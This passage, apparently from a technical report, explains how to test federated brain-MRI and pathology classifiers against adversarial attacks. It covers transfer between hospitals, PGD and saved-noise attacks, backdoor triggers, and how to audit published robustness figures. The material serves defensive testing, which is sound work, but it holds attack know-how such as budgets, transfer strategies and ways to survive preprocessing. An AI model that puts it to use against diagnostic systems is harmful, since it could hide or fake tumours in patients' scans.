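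| Embedded instruction | That the model reads text | Depends on size and contrast | A false or incomplete draft report | Yes, if the radiologist reads the scan itself |
| Generated anatomy | Training scans; no access to the model | Often not | A hidden cancer or a false one | Little, without other evidence |

For the ten hospitals' brain MRI classifier, a reasonable minimum is:

- **Unaltered scans and shuffled noise.** These give the error rate without an attack and the damage that noise does by itself.
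- **Targeted PGD from glioma to "no tumour".** The tester uses the final weights and a budget of 0.01, saves each scan in its normal file format and passes it through Hospital B's import software. FGSM is a useful quick check, since a model that fails after one step needs no longer test to prove it vulnerable.
- **Targeted PGD from "no tumour" to glioma.** This covers fraud and needless investigation.
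- **MI-FGSM.** It becomes essential if the attacker's weights may differ from the victim's, as with a former member or a personalised model.
- **One universal pattern,** built on some of Hospital A's patients and measured on others.
- **A smooth brightness field,** within the range of the hospitals' own scanners and compared with random fields of the same strength.

The tester should add patches if software ever acts on a scan that nobody looks at, and embedded text if the hospitals replace the classifier with a model that reads words. Generated anatomy needs a separate test with radiologists, ideally with a few altered scans mixed in among many ordinary ones. The tester should report that result alongside the model's robustness figures without averaging them together, because a model could resist every perturbation on the list and still misdiagnose a patient whose tumour someone has erased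 from the scan.

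## Testing whether an attack built at one hospital works at another

When two hospitals use different model weights or prepare scans differently, an attack built at one may fail at the other. A tester with access to all the hospitals' models can measure how well attacks transfer by building them against each hospital's model and trying them on the others.

### Every attacker against every victim

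Ten hospitals make 90 pairs of attacker and victim, counting each direction separately because an attack from A may work at B even if one from B fails at A. For each pair, the tester takes scans from the attacker's hospital and builds perturbations using the attacker's copy of the model. The tester then saves the perturbed scans as files and runs them through the victim's import and preprocessing steps. The tester should also try each attack on the attacker's own copy, because if it fails there, its failure elsewhere is not evidence of poor transfer.

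When all ten hospitals run the same final FedAvg weights, the attack's success rate should be about equally high at every victim hospital. A hospital where it is much lower probably runs an older version of the model or prepares its scans differently, and the tester should find out which before calling that hospital robust.

An average over pairs of hospitals can hide one dangerous attacker. If attacks built at each of eight hospitals succeed against Hospital B 5% of the time, and attacks built at a ninth succeed 95% of the time, the mean is only 15%. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), which covers 3,540 ordered pairs of detectors for faked images, warns that averages and tests that use a single attacking model can both hide this kind of risk.

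The tester also has to decide which scans to count. Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, count only images that both models read correctly before the attack and that fool the attacker's own model afterwards. Their transfer rate is the share of these that also fool the victim's model. Suppose an attack built at Hospital A is tried on 100 glioma scans. Hospital A's model reads 90 of them correctly, and the attack fools it on 80 of those. Hospital B's model reads 70 of those 80 correctly before the attack and 28 of the 70 afterwards, so the transfer rate is 42 out of 70, or 60%. In a test for missed tumours, only the scans that Hospital B's model now labels "no tumour" would count as transfers.

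Without this rule, a table of pairs can be misleading. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) attacked seven networks with images from four medical datasets and reported success rates of 91.1% to 93.4% between different vision transformers, a common type of image network. But they had not trained the networks on the medical tasks, and they counted every wrong label after the attack as a success. The networks would probably have made many of those errors on the unaltered images too.

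The test also needs a control attacker who has no access to the shared model. To simulate this outsider, the tester trains a substitute model without using the shared weights, builds perturbations on it for the same scans at the same budget, and applies them to the same victim models. The difference between the insider's and outsider's results estimates how much the attacker gains from holding a copy of the shared model. This estimate depends heavily on how good the substitute is, so the tester should describe the substitute's training data, architecture and starting weights.

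### The first measurements, on everyday photographs

Kim and colleagues appear to have been the first to measure evasion attacks between federated clients, in 2023. They divided each dataset unevenly among 40 clients and had every client attack all the others with 10-step PGD. They compared FedAvg, local training, in which each client trains alone, and FedEM, a personalised method in which each client's model is its own weighted mixture of three shared ones. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 and for CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits:

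| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy against insiders | Adversarial accuracy against outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FedAvg | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, local | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10, FedEM | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| CelebA, FedAvg | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| CelebA, local | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| CelebA, FedEM | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

With FedAvg, insiders fooled the other clients every time, as expected when all clients have identical weights. More surprisingly, outsiders did almost as well on CIFAR-10, where the insiders' advantage was two percentage points, compared with 13 on CelebA.

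One reason is that the control was strong, since the outsider's substitute was a second FedAvg model. The budget may be another. Kim and colleagues allowed an L2 change of 4.5 on both datasets, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and their CelebA images had 7,500. Spread evenly, the same budget changes each value by about 0.08 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on CelebA. When the budget is large enough for almost any attack to work, a test can't show which attacker has better information. A tester should therefore repeat the whole table of pairs at several budgets, including small ones.

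Local training looks robust on CIFAR-10 mainly because its models were already inaccurate, misclassifying 62% of the unaltered images. The columns also don't show accuracy on the same images before and after an attack, since Kim and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the victim's images and adversarial accuracy on the attacker's. A client trained on few pictures of ships would misclassify another client's ships with or without an attack. FedEM offers a more useful compromise, but its adversarial accuracy was only 0.13, so most attacks still succeeded.

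Clients varied widely around these averages. For FedEM on CelebA, adversarial accuracy against insiders had a mean of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 0.20. Some clients must have resisted far better than others, so a hospital could not judge its own risk from the average alone.

In further experiments on CIFAR-10, insiders' attacks became less successful when clients continued training the finished FedAvg model on their own data, but clean accuracy eventually fell as well. FedEM became easier to attack when the clients' data were more alike, or when several clients colluded by averaging the perturbations each had built for the same image.

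### Predicting transfer from the models

Kim and colleagues used two measures of similarity to explain these results. Inter-boundary distance compares how far an image has to move in a given direction before each model changes its label. For a model h, an image x and a direction d of length 1,

$$N_d(h,x)=\min\{t>0 : h(x+t\,d)\neq h(x)\}, \qquad I_d=\big|N_d(h_A,x)-N_d(h_V,x)\big|$$

Here h_A is the attacker's model and h_V is the victim's. The direction can point towards the nearest real image with another label, which shows how similarly the models behave on ordinary images. It can also point towards an adversarial image, which relates more directly to whether an attack transfers.

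Suppose that moving an image in an attack direction changes the output of the attacker's model after a distance of 2.0 and the victim's after 2.3. The inter-boundary distance is the difference, 0.3, and a perturbation of length 2.5 fools both models. If the victim's output changes only after 6.0, the inter-boundary distance is 4.0 and the same perturbation fools only the attacker's model. Because the measure is an absolute difference, it doesn't show which model's output changes first. If the victim's output changes after 0.5, the inter-boundary distance is 1.5, larger than in the first case, even though the victim is easier to fool. Testers should therefore keep the sign of the difference.

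In the adversarial direction, the average distance on CIFAR-10 was 0 for FedAvg, 4.48 for FedEM and 24.0 for local training. This order matches the attack results, but three training methods are too few to show how well the distance would predict transfer between two particular hospitals.

The other measure, gradient alignment, compares the directions in which small changes to the image raise each model's loss. A derivation by Li and colleagues shows why it matters. If the attacker moves a scan a short distance ε along its own model's gradient, the victim's loss rises by approximately

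$$\Delta \ell_V \approx \varepsilon\,\|g_V\|_2\cos\theta$$

where g_V is the victim's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. With identical weights the angle is zero and the attacker gets the full white-box effect. If the cosine is 0.5, the attacker gets half of it, and doubling the budget would make up the loss. The approximation holds only for small changes, so a tester can use it to pick out the hospital pairs most at risk, but not to replace the attack itself.

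### Attackers who have data but not the weights

Li and colleagues studied clients who take part honestly in federated training and later train a substitute model on their own data, without using the shared weights. They argue that companies such as Google protect the shared model inside an encrypted app. A hospital can usually access its copy more easily, but the experiment also applies to a hospital that left the federation and deleted the model but kept its scans.

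They first measured how well attacks transfer to a federated model from substitutes trained in two different ways:

| Attacker's substitute | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Small network, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separately trained federated model | 99.83% | 76.32% | 95.60% |
| A model trained on pooled data | 71.94% | 56.59% | 54.00% |

(ImageNet200 is a larger set of photographs. The budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet200.)

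The 99.83% rate supports the view that Kim and colleagues' outsider was unusually strong, because that outsider was also a separately trained federated model. An outsider gains a great deal by imitating the victim's training method, at least when the data are similar.

With ten clients, a substitute trained on one client's data achieved a transfer rate above 60%, and training on data from two clients raised it to 90%. In a group of ten hospitals, a former member may therefore remain a threat even after it deletes the shared model. But Li and colleagues split the photographs at random into equal parts, so each client's data was representative of the whole set. One hospital's scans are seldom as representative of the scans at the other nine.

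Li and colleagues also found that attacks built on a substitute model transferred less well when more clients took part, when the clients' data differed more, or when the server averaged more clients' models in each round. These findings apply to attackers who don't have the model's weights, so enlarging a federation doesn't protect it from a member who holds the final model.

Public starting weights can also help an outsider attack a model. Developers often start from a backbone, a published network already trained on general images. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that attacks built from the backbone's weights alone worked almost as well against models fine-tuned from it as white-box attacks, which use the target model's own weights. In such a case, the hospitals' private training gives little protection against an outsider who has the backbone.

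Bortsova and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between medical imaging models, though not federated ones. When the attacker's and victim's networks had the same kind of public pre-training, attacks lowered the AUC on retinal images from 0.94 to 0.24, even though the architectures differed. When only the victim's network was pre-trained, attacks lowered the AUC only to 0.80, even with the same architecture. Models with the same architecture were also substantially harder to attack when the attacker's model had learned from different patients, in a separate half of a dataset, than when both had learned from the same half. In a hospital test, the outside attacker's model should therefore start from the same public weights as the shared model, if there are any, and train on other patients.

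### Brain MRI and pathology with three clients

Darzi and colleagues applied the test to medical images in two 2023 studies. They used brain MRI scans, with separate results for gliomas and meningiomas, and small images of lymph-node tissue. Three simulated clients held different portions of the data and trained a small network with FedAvg for 50 rounds. Each client took a turn as the attacker.

FedAvg would normally give the three clients identical models, but theirs differed slightly because the researchers used differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about a single patient from a model. The clients added noise to their weights, and the server added noise to the copies it sent back. The attacker therefore had a model similar to the victim's, but not an exact copy.

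Attacks worked well on the attacker's own copy of the model in every setting, but fooled the other clients' models only about 40% to 60% of the time in the step-size tests. Darzi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the privacy noise, though they call it an unreliable defence. Their explanation is reasonable, but they report no matching experiment without the noise, so its contribution is unknown. Noise also tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered images, which was only 61.84% for glioma.

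The budget had a large effect on success, which fell noticeably at 0.01. The best range for the attacker was 0.03 to 0.05. The headline rates come from a budget of 0.05, so they are not a good estimate of risk for a hospital that expects attackers to stay within 0.01. Attacks on pathology images were consistently more successful than those on MRI scans, so a result for one type of image may not hold for another.

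Darzi and colleagues averaged their main success rates over all the clients, apparently including the attacker, which can make an attack seem to work better at other hospitals than it does. For example, if an attack fools the attacker's own model every time and the average over three clients is 64%, the average for the other two is only 46%. Reporting a separate rate for each pair of attacker and target would avoid this problem.

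### A head start from earlier training rounds

In the companion study by Darzi and colleagues, the attack starts from noise saved during the last five or ten training rounds. In each of those rounds, the attacker calculates how to change an image to move the current model's output away from its output for the clean image, then uses the result to update the saved noise and trims the noise to the budget.

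The shared model changes slightly each round, so the pattern accumulates adjustments that affected several related models. These adjustments are less likely to depend on the quirks of one set of weights, so they may work better on another client's noisy copy. The reasoning is similar to that for momentum, except that the gradients come from successive models instead of successive steps on one model.

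| Images | 20-step PGD | 40-step PGD | One step from ten rounds of saved noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 27.52% in 3.423 s | 32.99% in 6.794 s | 63.92% in 0.217 s |
| Glioma | 51.83% in 3.420 s | 63.77% in 6.793 s | 70.55% in 0.216 s |
| Pathology | 60.98% in 5.464 s | 82.27% in 10.843 s | 90.92% in 0.354 s |

The reported times almost certainly leave out the work done during training. For meningioma, 40 steps took 6.794 seconds, or about 0.17 seconds each, so the reported 0.217 seconds is enough for only one step and a small overhead. Ten earlier updates, one per round, would add about 1.7 seconds. If the attacker updated the noise once in each of the 20 local training passes per round, as one passage suggests, the updates would add about 34 seconds, five times as long as the 40-step attack.

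This matters less than it may seem, because an attacker can do the earlier work without time pressure. Getting the target scans in time for training is harder, and an attacker who already has them usually has the seven seconds an ordinary attack takes. The saved noise would be more useful if it worked on new patients. A tester could check this by building the noise on one group of scans and applying it to another, as with a universal pattern.

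The increase in success could matter more than the time saved, but the comparison is uneven because 40 steps of 0.001 can move a pixel by at most 0.04, less than the full budget of 0.05. The benefit was less consistent in a separate measurement limited to images that had already fooled the attacker's model. There, starting FGSM from ten rounds of saved noise raised transfer on glioma from 82.32% to 89.98%, but lowered it on pathology from 90.67% to 85.98% and left meningioma almost unchanged. Saved noise is worth adding to the test alongside PGD, but not as a replacement for it.

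### Does a similar mix of patients make an attack transfer?

Xiong and colleagues tried to answer this question mathematically in August 2026. Their theorem gives an upper limit on the difference between the attacker's and victim's losses on the same adversarial image. If the difference is small and the attacker's loss is high, the victim's loss must also be high, so the attack will probably transfer.

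The printed theorem contains two errors, which the proof and the experiments help to correct. With those corrections, the bound is

$$\big|\ell(f_{w_A}(x'),y)-\ell(f_{w_V}(x'),y)\big| \le \iota\,\eta\,D\sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^{\,l}\,G_l, \qquad D=\sum_{c}\big|p_V(c)-p_A(c)\big|$$

Here x′ is the altered scan, and p_A(c) and p_V(c) are the shares of label c in the attacker's and victim's training data. The constant ι limits how quickly the loss changes with the weights, η is the learning rate, and m is the number of local training steps in a round. G_l is the largest gradient l + 1 steps before the end of the round, and b is a growth factor.

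In the proof, both hospitals start the round with the same weights. Each local step multiplies any existing gap between their weights by b and adds a new gap, proportional to D, because the hospitals have different mixes of labels. Summing these gaps over the round gives a limit on the distance between the two sets of weights, and multiplying that limit by ι gives a limit on the loss gap.

Suppose 80% of Hospital A's training scans show a glioma and 20% show no tumour, while Hospital B's shares are 40% and 60%. The distribution term is

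$$D = |0.4-0.8| + |0.6-0.2| = 0.8$$

The printed version adds the differences before taking the absolute value, which gives −0.4 + 0.4 = 0. The result would be zero for any two hospitals, because each hospital's shares add up to 1. The mistake seems to come from the proof treating the gradient as the same for every label and moving it outside the sum. The experiments use the correct distance. The other error is a plus sign between D and the sum over training steps, where the proof multiplies them.

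If Hospital C has 70% gliomas and 30% healthy scans, its distance from Hospital A is 0.2. With everything else equal, the bound for A and C is a quarter of the bound for A and B. This suggests that an attack from A should transfer more reliably to C than to B, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The bound is only an upper limit on the loss gap, so the gap between A and B could still be small, and we can't conclude that Hospital B is safe because its patients are different.

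The theorem's assumptions are a bigger problem for medical images than for photographs. The proof uses the same gradient function for a given label at every client, which amounts to assuming that gliomas look the same at every hospital. Two hospitals with the same share of gliomas but different scanners would have D = 0, and the theorem would wrongly predict identical local weights. The theorem also requires both models to start the round together. Xiong and colleagues include former clients in their threat model, but a hospital that left at round 30 and attacks the model from round 50 does not meet this condition.

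The limit can also be too loose to be useful. Because label shares add up to 1, the growth factor simplifies to b = 1 + η(γ − μ), where η is the learning rate, γ limits how quickly the gradient changes and μ is the strength of the FedProx penalty. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a γ that exceeds μ by 10, b is 1.1. After 100 local steps, the powers of b add up to nearly 138,000, so the limit allows almost any loss gap.

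The experiments are more informative than the theorem. Xiong and colleagues trained FedProx models with 10 or 100 clients on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Attack success dropped sharply as the distance between the attacker's and victim's weights grew. The loss gap increased with the difference in label mix, with rank correlations of somewhat over 0.4 and 0.5 on the two datasets. These correlations are moderate, so label mix leaves much of the variation between attacker-victim pairs unexplained.

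Differences in label mix between clients did not protect undefended models in the main comparison. Xiong and colleagues ran four 100-step attacks at a budget of 8/255, and adversarial accuracy was below 1% whether the clients' data were alike or not. They write that attacks tended to be slightly less effective on dissimilar clients, but figures reported only as "below 1%" are too coarse to show this. As with Kim and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, a smaller budget might have revealed a difference.

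### Which conditions matter most

Identical weights are the clearest danger. The evidence for the other conditions is weaker and comes mostly from photographs:

| Condition | Effect on transfer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Similar patients or training data | Raises it | Li and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues on photographs; Bortsova and colleagues on medical images |
| The same public starting weights | Usually raises it | Bortsova and colleagues found this for eye and chest images, but not consistently for pathology |
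| Standardised preprocessing | Probably raises it | Darzi and colleagues argue this but did not test it |
| Personalised models or further local training | Lowers it | Kim and colleagues on photographs |
| Separate privacy noise in each copy | May lower it | Darzi and colleagues, without a noise-free comparison |

Preprocessing should be tested in a separate experiment because it can remove the attacker's changes to a scan. For example, if four neighbouring pixels change by +0.01, −0.01, +0.01 and −0.01, and Hospital B shrinks the image by averaging that block of four, the changes cancel before the image reaches the model. If both hospitals shrink scans in the same way, the attacker can choose changes that survive. Darzi and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals avoid uniform pipelines, though they acknowledge that this could reduce performance. An attacker who learns Hospital B's procedure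 can account for it when calculating the changes, so the tester should run each pair with and without that knowledge.

No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured attack transfer between federated models trained on data from real, separate hospitals. Fime and colleagues come closest among recent medical studies, with five simulated clients, but they report overall results rather than results for each pair of clients. On abdominal CT images, PGD at a budget of 0.01 left FedAvg with 77.0% accuracy, FedBN with 2.8% and FedPer with 0.8%. These results are compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that personalisation helps, because Fime and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the attacked client's weights, including the personalised ones.

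A tester could begin to fill this gap with public data. WILDS-Camelyon17 contains lymph-node images from five hospitals, so each can act as a client with its own patients and equipment. *FedDAG* (2025) reports that FedAvg's accuracy on this dataset at a hospital left out of training ranged from 71.4% to 91.4%, depending on the hospital. Because accuracy varies this much before any attack, the tester must count only images that the victim model classifies correctly when unaltered. The five hospitals give 20 ordered pairs in which an attack built at one is tried at another, few enough to test at several attack budgets with FedAvg, FedBN and an outsider's substitute model.

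## Checking whether robustness figures can be trusted

A published figure for adversarial accuracy is only an upper limit, because a better attack might lower it. Mistakes in running an attack therefore tend to make a model look more robust than it is. If accuracy under attack is 2%, a reader can believe that the model is vulnerable even if the attack was poor, but if it is 77%, the reader has to find out whether the model was strong or the attack weak. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes tests for this, several of which need only the numbers in the paper being checked.

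The April 2026 study by Fime and colleagues is useful for practising these checks because it contains hundreds of results. They simulated five clients, each with one dominant class, and trained a small classifier on top of CLIP's frozen image encoder for 50 rounds. The images came from MedMNIST, a public collection of small medical images. OrganAMNIST shows 11 organs on abdominal CT, PathMNIST shows nine kinds of bowel tissue, and TissueMNIST shows eight types of kidney cell. Naming an organ or a cell type is not a diagnosis, and MedMNIST's makers warn that the collection is not intended for clinical use.

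Fime and colleagues compared four training methods under FGSM, BIM, PGD and MI-FGSM at three strengths. The table gives accuracy before the attack and under PGD at the smallest budget, 0.01:

| Method | OrganAMNIST | PathMNIST | TissueMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 90.1% → 77.0% | 84.7% → 37.8% | 59.0% → 3.7% |
| FedProx | 76.1% → 5.6% | 75.5% → 5.0% | 46.0% → 0.1% |
| FedBN | 72.9% → 2.8% | 72.9% → 1.5% | 41.7% → 0.0% |
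| FedPer | 40.8% → 0.8% | 75.8% → 0.1% | 46.0% → 0.0% |

The paper's conclusion that these models are highly vulnerable is hard to dispute for most of the table. The doubtful results are FedAvg's apparent resistance on OrganAMNIST, the comparison between methods, and the results for the two defences.

### Could the attack use its whole budget?

An iterative attack cannot move a pixel further than the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Call this distance the reach, r. BIM and MI-FGSM start from the original image, so they can use the whole budget ε only if r is at least ε. Fime and colleagues' iterative attacks take 10 steps, which is too few at every strength. The last three columns show the accuracy left to FedAvg on OrganAMNIST:

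| Strength | Budget | Step size | Reach | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.006 | 66.3% | 74.2% | 77.0% |
| Medium | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 56.3% | 62.8% | 64.4% |
| Strong | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.030 | 53.7% | 48.7% | 49.1% |

Carlini and colleagues advise checking that iterative attacks do more damage than one-step attacks. Here FGSM, a one-step attack, does more damage than the iterative BIM at the weak and medium strengths, a sign that BIM could not move pixels as far. The expected order returns when both attacks can move pixels equally far. With a limit of 0.010 per pixel, accuracy is 62.8% under BIM and 66.3% under FGSM, and with a limit of 0.030 it is 48.7% and 56.3%.

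PGD's random start changes the calculation. A pixel can start near the edge of the budget and reach it in a few steps, but it can also start on the wrong side of its original value and spend its steps coming back. Suppose that starting points are spread evenly between −ε and +ε and that every step goes in the same direction. For a reach of up to 2ε, the average change in the useful direction is

$$\bar{d} = r - \frac{r^2}{4\varepsilon}$$

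The formula gives PGD a reach of 0.0051, 0.0092 and 0.0255 at the three attack strengths, each slightly less than BIM's. PGD also did slightly less damage than BIM at all three strengths, as the formula would suggest. PGD needs a reach of 2ε, enough to cross from one edge of the allowed perturbation range to the other, to guarantee that it can use its whole budget.

FedAvg's 77.0% overestimates its accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.01, because FGSM stays within the same budget and lowers accuracy to 66.3%. A properly run PGD attack would probably lower it further. Carlini and colleagues also recommend scoring each scan against the attack that works best on it. If FGSM causes errors on scans 1 to 30 out of 100 and BIM causes errors on scans 11 to 40, each has a success rate of 30%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 40 scans.

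The same check applies to the PGD attacks of Darzi and colleagues. Their 20 or 40 steps of 0.001 add up to at most 0.02 or 0.04, less than the 0.05 budget. Allowing for the random start, the average useful change is only 0.018 or 0.032, whereas the attack that starts from saved noise could already fill the budget before taking its single step. Darzi and colleagues tested several step sizes and found that 0.005 worked best, and 20 steps of that size can cross the full allowed range of 2ε, but their main comparison used 0.001.

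Another test from Carlini and colleagues is to double the number of steps, which should not raise the success rate if the attack has run long enough. Going from 20 to 40 steps raised the success rate of Darzi's attacks by 5 points on meningioma, 12 on glioma and 21 on pathology. These baselines had not converged, so the advantage of saved noise over a well-tuned PGD attack remains unknown.

A long enough attack can still fail if the model's gradients are misleading. Fime's FedAvg and FedProx models shared a frozen encoder and differed mainly in a penalty during training, yet weak PGD left FedAvg with 77.0% accuracy on OrganAMNIST and FedProx with 5.6%. A tester could build perturbations on the FedProx model and try them on FedAvg. If they worked better than perturbations built on FedAvg itself, the 77.0% would reflect misleading gradients. The tester could also check the result with an attack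 that uses only the model's outputs. Adding more variants of BIM would be of little use, since Carlini and colleagues regard BIM and PGD as nearly identical.

### Who is in the average, and how many scans?

Darzi and colleagues report a 63.92% attack success rate for meningioma, but this average appears to include the attacker's own model. The average over the two other clients would then be 46% if the attack always fooled the attacker's model, or 51% if it fooled that model 90% of the time. Both figures fit the paper's separate statement that attacks fooled the other clients around 40% to 60% of the time.

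The calculation also shows that the baseline is weak. The average success rate for 20-step PGD was 27.52%, so the three rates add up to 82.6%. The attacker's own rate cannot exceed that sum, so the attack failed on at least 17% of scans even with the exact weights. White-box PGD at a budget of 0.05 should do much better.

Each client had 100 test scans per scenario. For a success rate p measured on n independent scans, the 95% margin of error is approximately

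$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If an attack fools a model on 64 of 100 scans, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way, so the attack's true success rate against that model could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 73%. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 980 scans. To compare two attacks on the same scans, the tester should count the scans on which only one attack fooled the model, because the other scans show no difference between them.

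Fime and colleagues had far more images. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *MedMNIST v2*, list 17,778 test images for OrganAMNIST, which gives a margin of only 0.7 points around 66.3%. But those images come from 70 CT scans, about 254 from each, and images from one patient resemble each other. If results within a scan have a correlation of 0.05 (an assumed value), the 17,778 images carry about as much information as 1,300 independent ones:

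$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{17{,}778}{1 + 253 \times 0.05} \approx 1{,}300$$

The margin then grows to 2.6 points. TissueMNIST is a more extreme case, with 236,386 cells from only three tissue specimens. Its huge test set provides a lot of information about those specimens but very little about how results would vary between patients.

### Was the model working before the attack?

Fime and colleagues tested two defences that act on each image as the model processes it. Test-Time Counter-Attack (TTC) adds a small perturbation to a suspicious image to push its representation away from where the attacker moved it. CLIPure adjusts the representation directly to make it more likely under its model of clean images.

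On TissueMNIST, FedAvg with TTC scored 32.07% under all four attacks at all three strengths. Twelve identical scores suggest that the model had failed and was giving every image the same label, which would fix its accuracy at that label's share of the test set. The same 32.07% appears in the study's backdoor experiment for both FedAvg and FedPer.

A model that gave every image the same label would score 12.5% if TissueMNIST's eight cell types were equally common, but the classes are far from equal. *SORA* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, describes the imbalance as significant. Readers can check whether it explains the score by counting the public labels. If the largest class contains between 15,161 and 15,165 of the 47,280 test images, giving every image that label would produce the same score.

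This baseline matters for the undefended models too. FedBN's clean accuracy on TissueMNIST was 41.7%, less than 10 points above the score suspected to come from giving every image the same answer. In *Rethinking model prototyping through the MedMNIST+ dataset collection* (2024), a related CLIP encoder reached 56.6% on 28-pixel images and 66.3% on 224-pixel ones with ordinary training. FedAvg's 59.0% looks reasonable beside these figures, but the other three methods had much less accuracy for an attack to remove.

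Balanced accuracy makes it easier to spot a model that gives every image the same answer. It averages the share of correct outputs within each class, so such a model always scores 12.5% on eight classes. *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023) uses this measure for TissueMNIST. Fime and colleagues say they report macro-averaged recall, which is the same measure, but in their table it equals ordinary accuracy for every method and dataset. That would be very unlikely with classes of unequal size, so they probably weighted each class by its size, which makes recall equal to accuracy.

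A low attack success rate can also come from a broken model. Fime's undefended results fit a definition of success as the share of all images whose label changes. Under this definition, every image that the model read correctly before the attack either stays correct or changes label, so

$$\text{clean accuracy} \le \text{adversarial accuracy} + \text{attack success rate}$$

In an additional experiment, Fime and colleagues trained the whole CLIP model instead of freezing the encoder. Weak PGD had a success rate of only 8.8% against FedAvg on OrganAMNIST. But adversarial accuracy was 5.2%, so clean accuracy was at most 14%, and guessing among 11 organs would score about 9%. The success rate was low because the model classified few images correctly even without the attack.

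FedBN had the opposite result in that experiment, keeping 96.4% accuracy under weak PGD, compared with 2.8% when the encoder was frozen. Fime and colleagues attribute this to its local normalisation, which they had blamed for the earlier failure. Nothing in the training was meant to make the model robust, so a tester should suspect the attack first. Carlini and colleagues suggest raising the perturbation budget until accuracy falls to the level of guessing. With a budget of 0.5 on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any image plain grey, so if the model still appears accurate, the attack is faulty.

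### Did the defences help?

A defence should raise accuracy under attack without lowering it much on clean scans. For FedAvg on OrganAMNIST, both defences lowered accuracy under weak PGD, from 77.0% with no defence to 73.8% with CLIPure and 21.0% with TTC. CLIPure raised accuracy from 49.1% to 53.2% under strong PGD, but made no real difference to FedAvg on TissueMNIST.

Fime and colleagues write that the TTC defense consistently reduces attack success and partially recovers accuracy. TTC did raise FedPer's accuracy on OrganAMNIST under weak PGD, from 0.8% to 8.0%. But for FedAvg, the attack success rate was 13.6% both without a defense and with TTC, and 13.5% with CLIPure, even though the two defended models differed in accuracy by more than 50 points.

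If TTC makes FedAvg give every TissueMNIST image the same answer, no attack can change a label and the attack success rate should be zero. The reported rates are 63.7% to 72.9%, almost the same as without a defence, so the researchers may have calculated them on the undefended model. Until they release the outputs for each image, the success rates for these defences are not usable evidence.

The defended models also faced the same attacks as the undefended models. A convincing test would use adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. TTC did at least slow the model less than CLIPure did. The model took about 1.2 times as long to read an image with TTC, compared with 1.8 times with CLIPure.

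Backdoor success rates can also mislead when accuracy on ordinary images is low. On TissueMNIST, the FedAvg model gave the attacker's label to 100% of images carrying the trigger, but its accuracy on ordinary images was 32.07%. A model that gives every image the attacker's label would produce both figures without having learned the trigger. On OrganAMNIST, poisoning cut the FedAvg model's accuracy on ordinary images from 90.1% to 33.2%, a drop that anyone testing the model before use would notice.

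The FedProx result on TissueMNIST is more convincing because clean accuracy after poisoning was 45.0%, close to the original 46.0%, and the trigger worked on 99.8% of images. The result still lacks a control measuring how often the poisoned model gives the attacker's label to images without the trigger.

### Repeated and impossible numbers

Readers can spot some errors without knowing machine learning. At the strong setting on OrganAMNIST, FedBN and FedPer have the same accuracy and attack success rate under each of the four attacks. Under FGSM, for example, both have 18.46% accuracy and a 71.63% attack success rate. Their clean accuracies differ by 32 points, so this is almost certainly a copying mistake. One method's figures should be disregarded, but readers cannot tell which.

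The spread between repeated runs can be impossible too. Fime and colleagues report the defended results as means over three runs with a standard deviation, and several entries read 0.00 ± 0.20. Accuracy cannot be negative, so a mean of zero requires all three runs to be zero, with no spread. More generally, if three non-negative values have a mean of m, their standard deviation can be at most

$$s_{\max} = \sqrt{3}\,m$$

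which happens when two values are zero and the third is 3m. An entry of 0.10 ± 0.30 fails this test as well, because the limit is 0.17. The twelve scores of 32.07% have reported deviations of 0.35 to 0.39, though runs that really varied so much would hardly give the same mean every time.

Accuracy that rises as the attack gets stronger is another sign that a robustness figure may be unreliable. With CLIPure, FedPer's accuracy on PathMNIST rose from 24.6% under weak PGD to 48.5% under strong PGD. An attacker with a larger budget can still use the smaller perturbation, so true worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the budget. Accuracy under FGSM can rise because its single long step can overshoot, but then its result at the larger budget isn't the worst case either.

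### Could a person see the change, and could a file store it?

The strongest perturbation budget, 0.05, failed the study's own similarity test on all three datasets, so the collapses in model performance at that budget don't support claims about unnoticeable attacks.

A reader can also check which attack the similarity scores describe. Each image entered the model as 224 × 224 pixels in three colour channels, or 150,528 values. If every value moves by 0.01, the L2 size of the change is

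$$0.01 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 3.88$$

Fime and colleagues report a score of 3.880 for PathMNIST, so the attack they measured used the full budget everywhere. BIM with a reach of 0.006 could not have scored above 2.33, so the scores probably describe FGSM, and BIM's changes to the images would have been harder to see. Even the strong BIM attack changed no pixel by more than 0.03, so it may have been no more visible than the medium FGSM attack.

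The 150,528 values also affect whether an attack can be delivered. The original images have only 28 × 28 pixels, and the CT and kidney-cell images are grey. Enlarging them gives the attacker 64 pixels for each original one, and copying them into three channels lets the attacker add colour to a grey CT image. A greyscale file could not store that colour, which is another reason to measure success after saving and reloading the altered scan.

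### Did the experiment test the claim?

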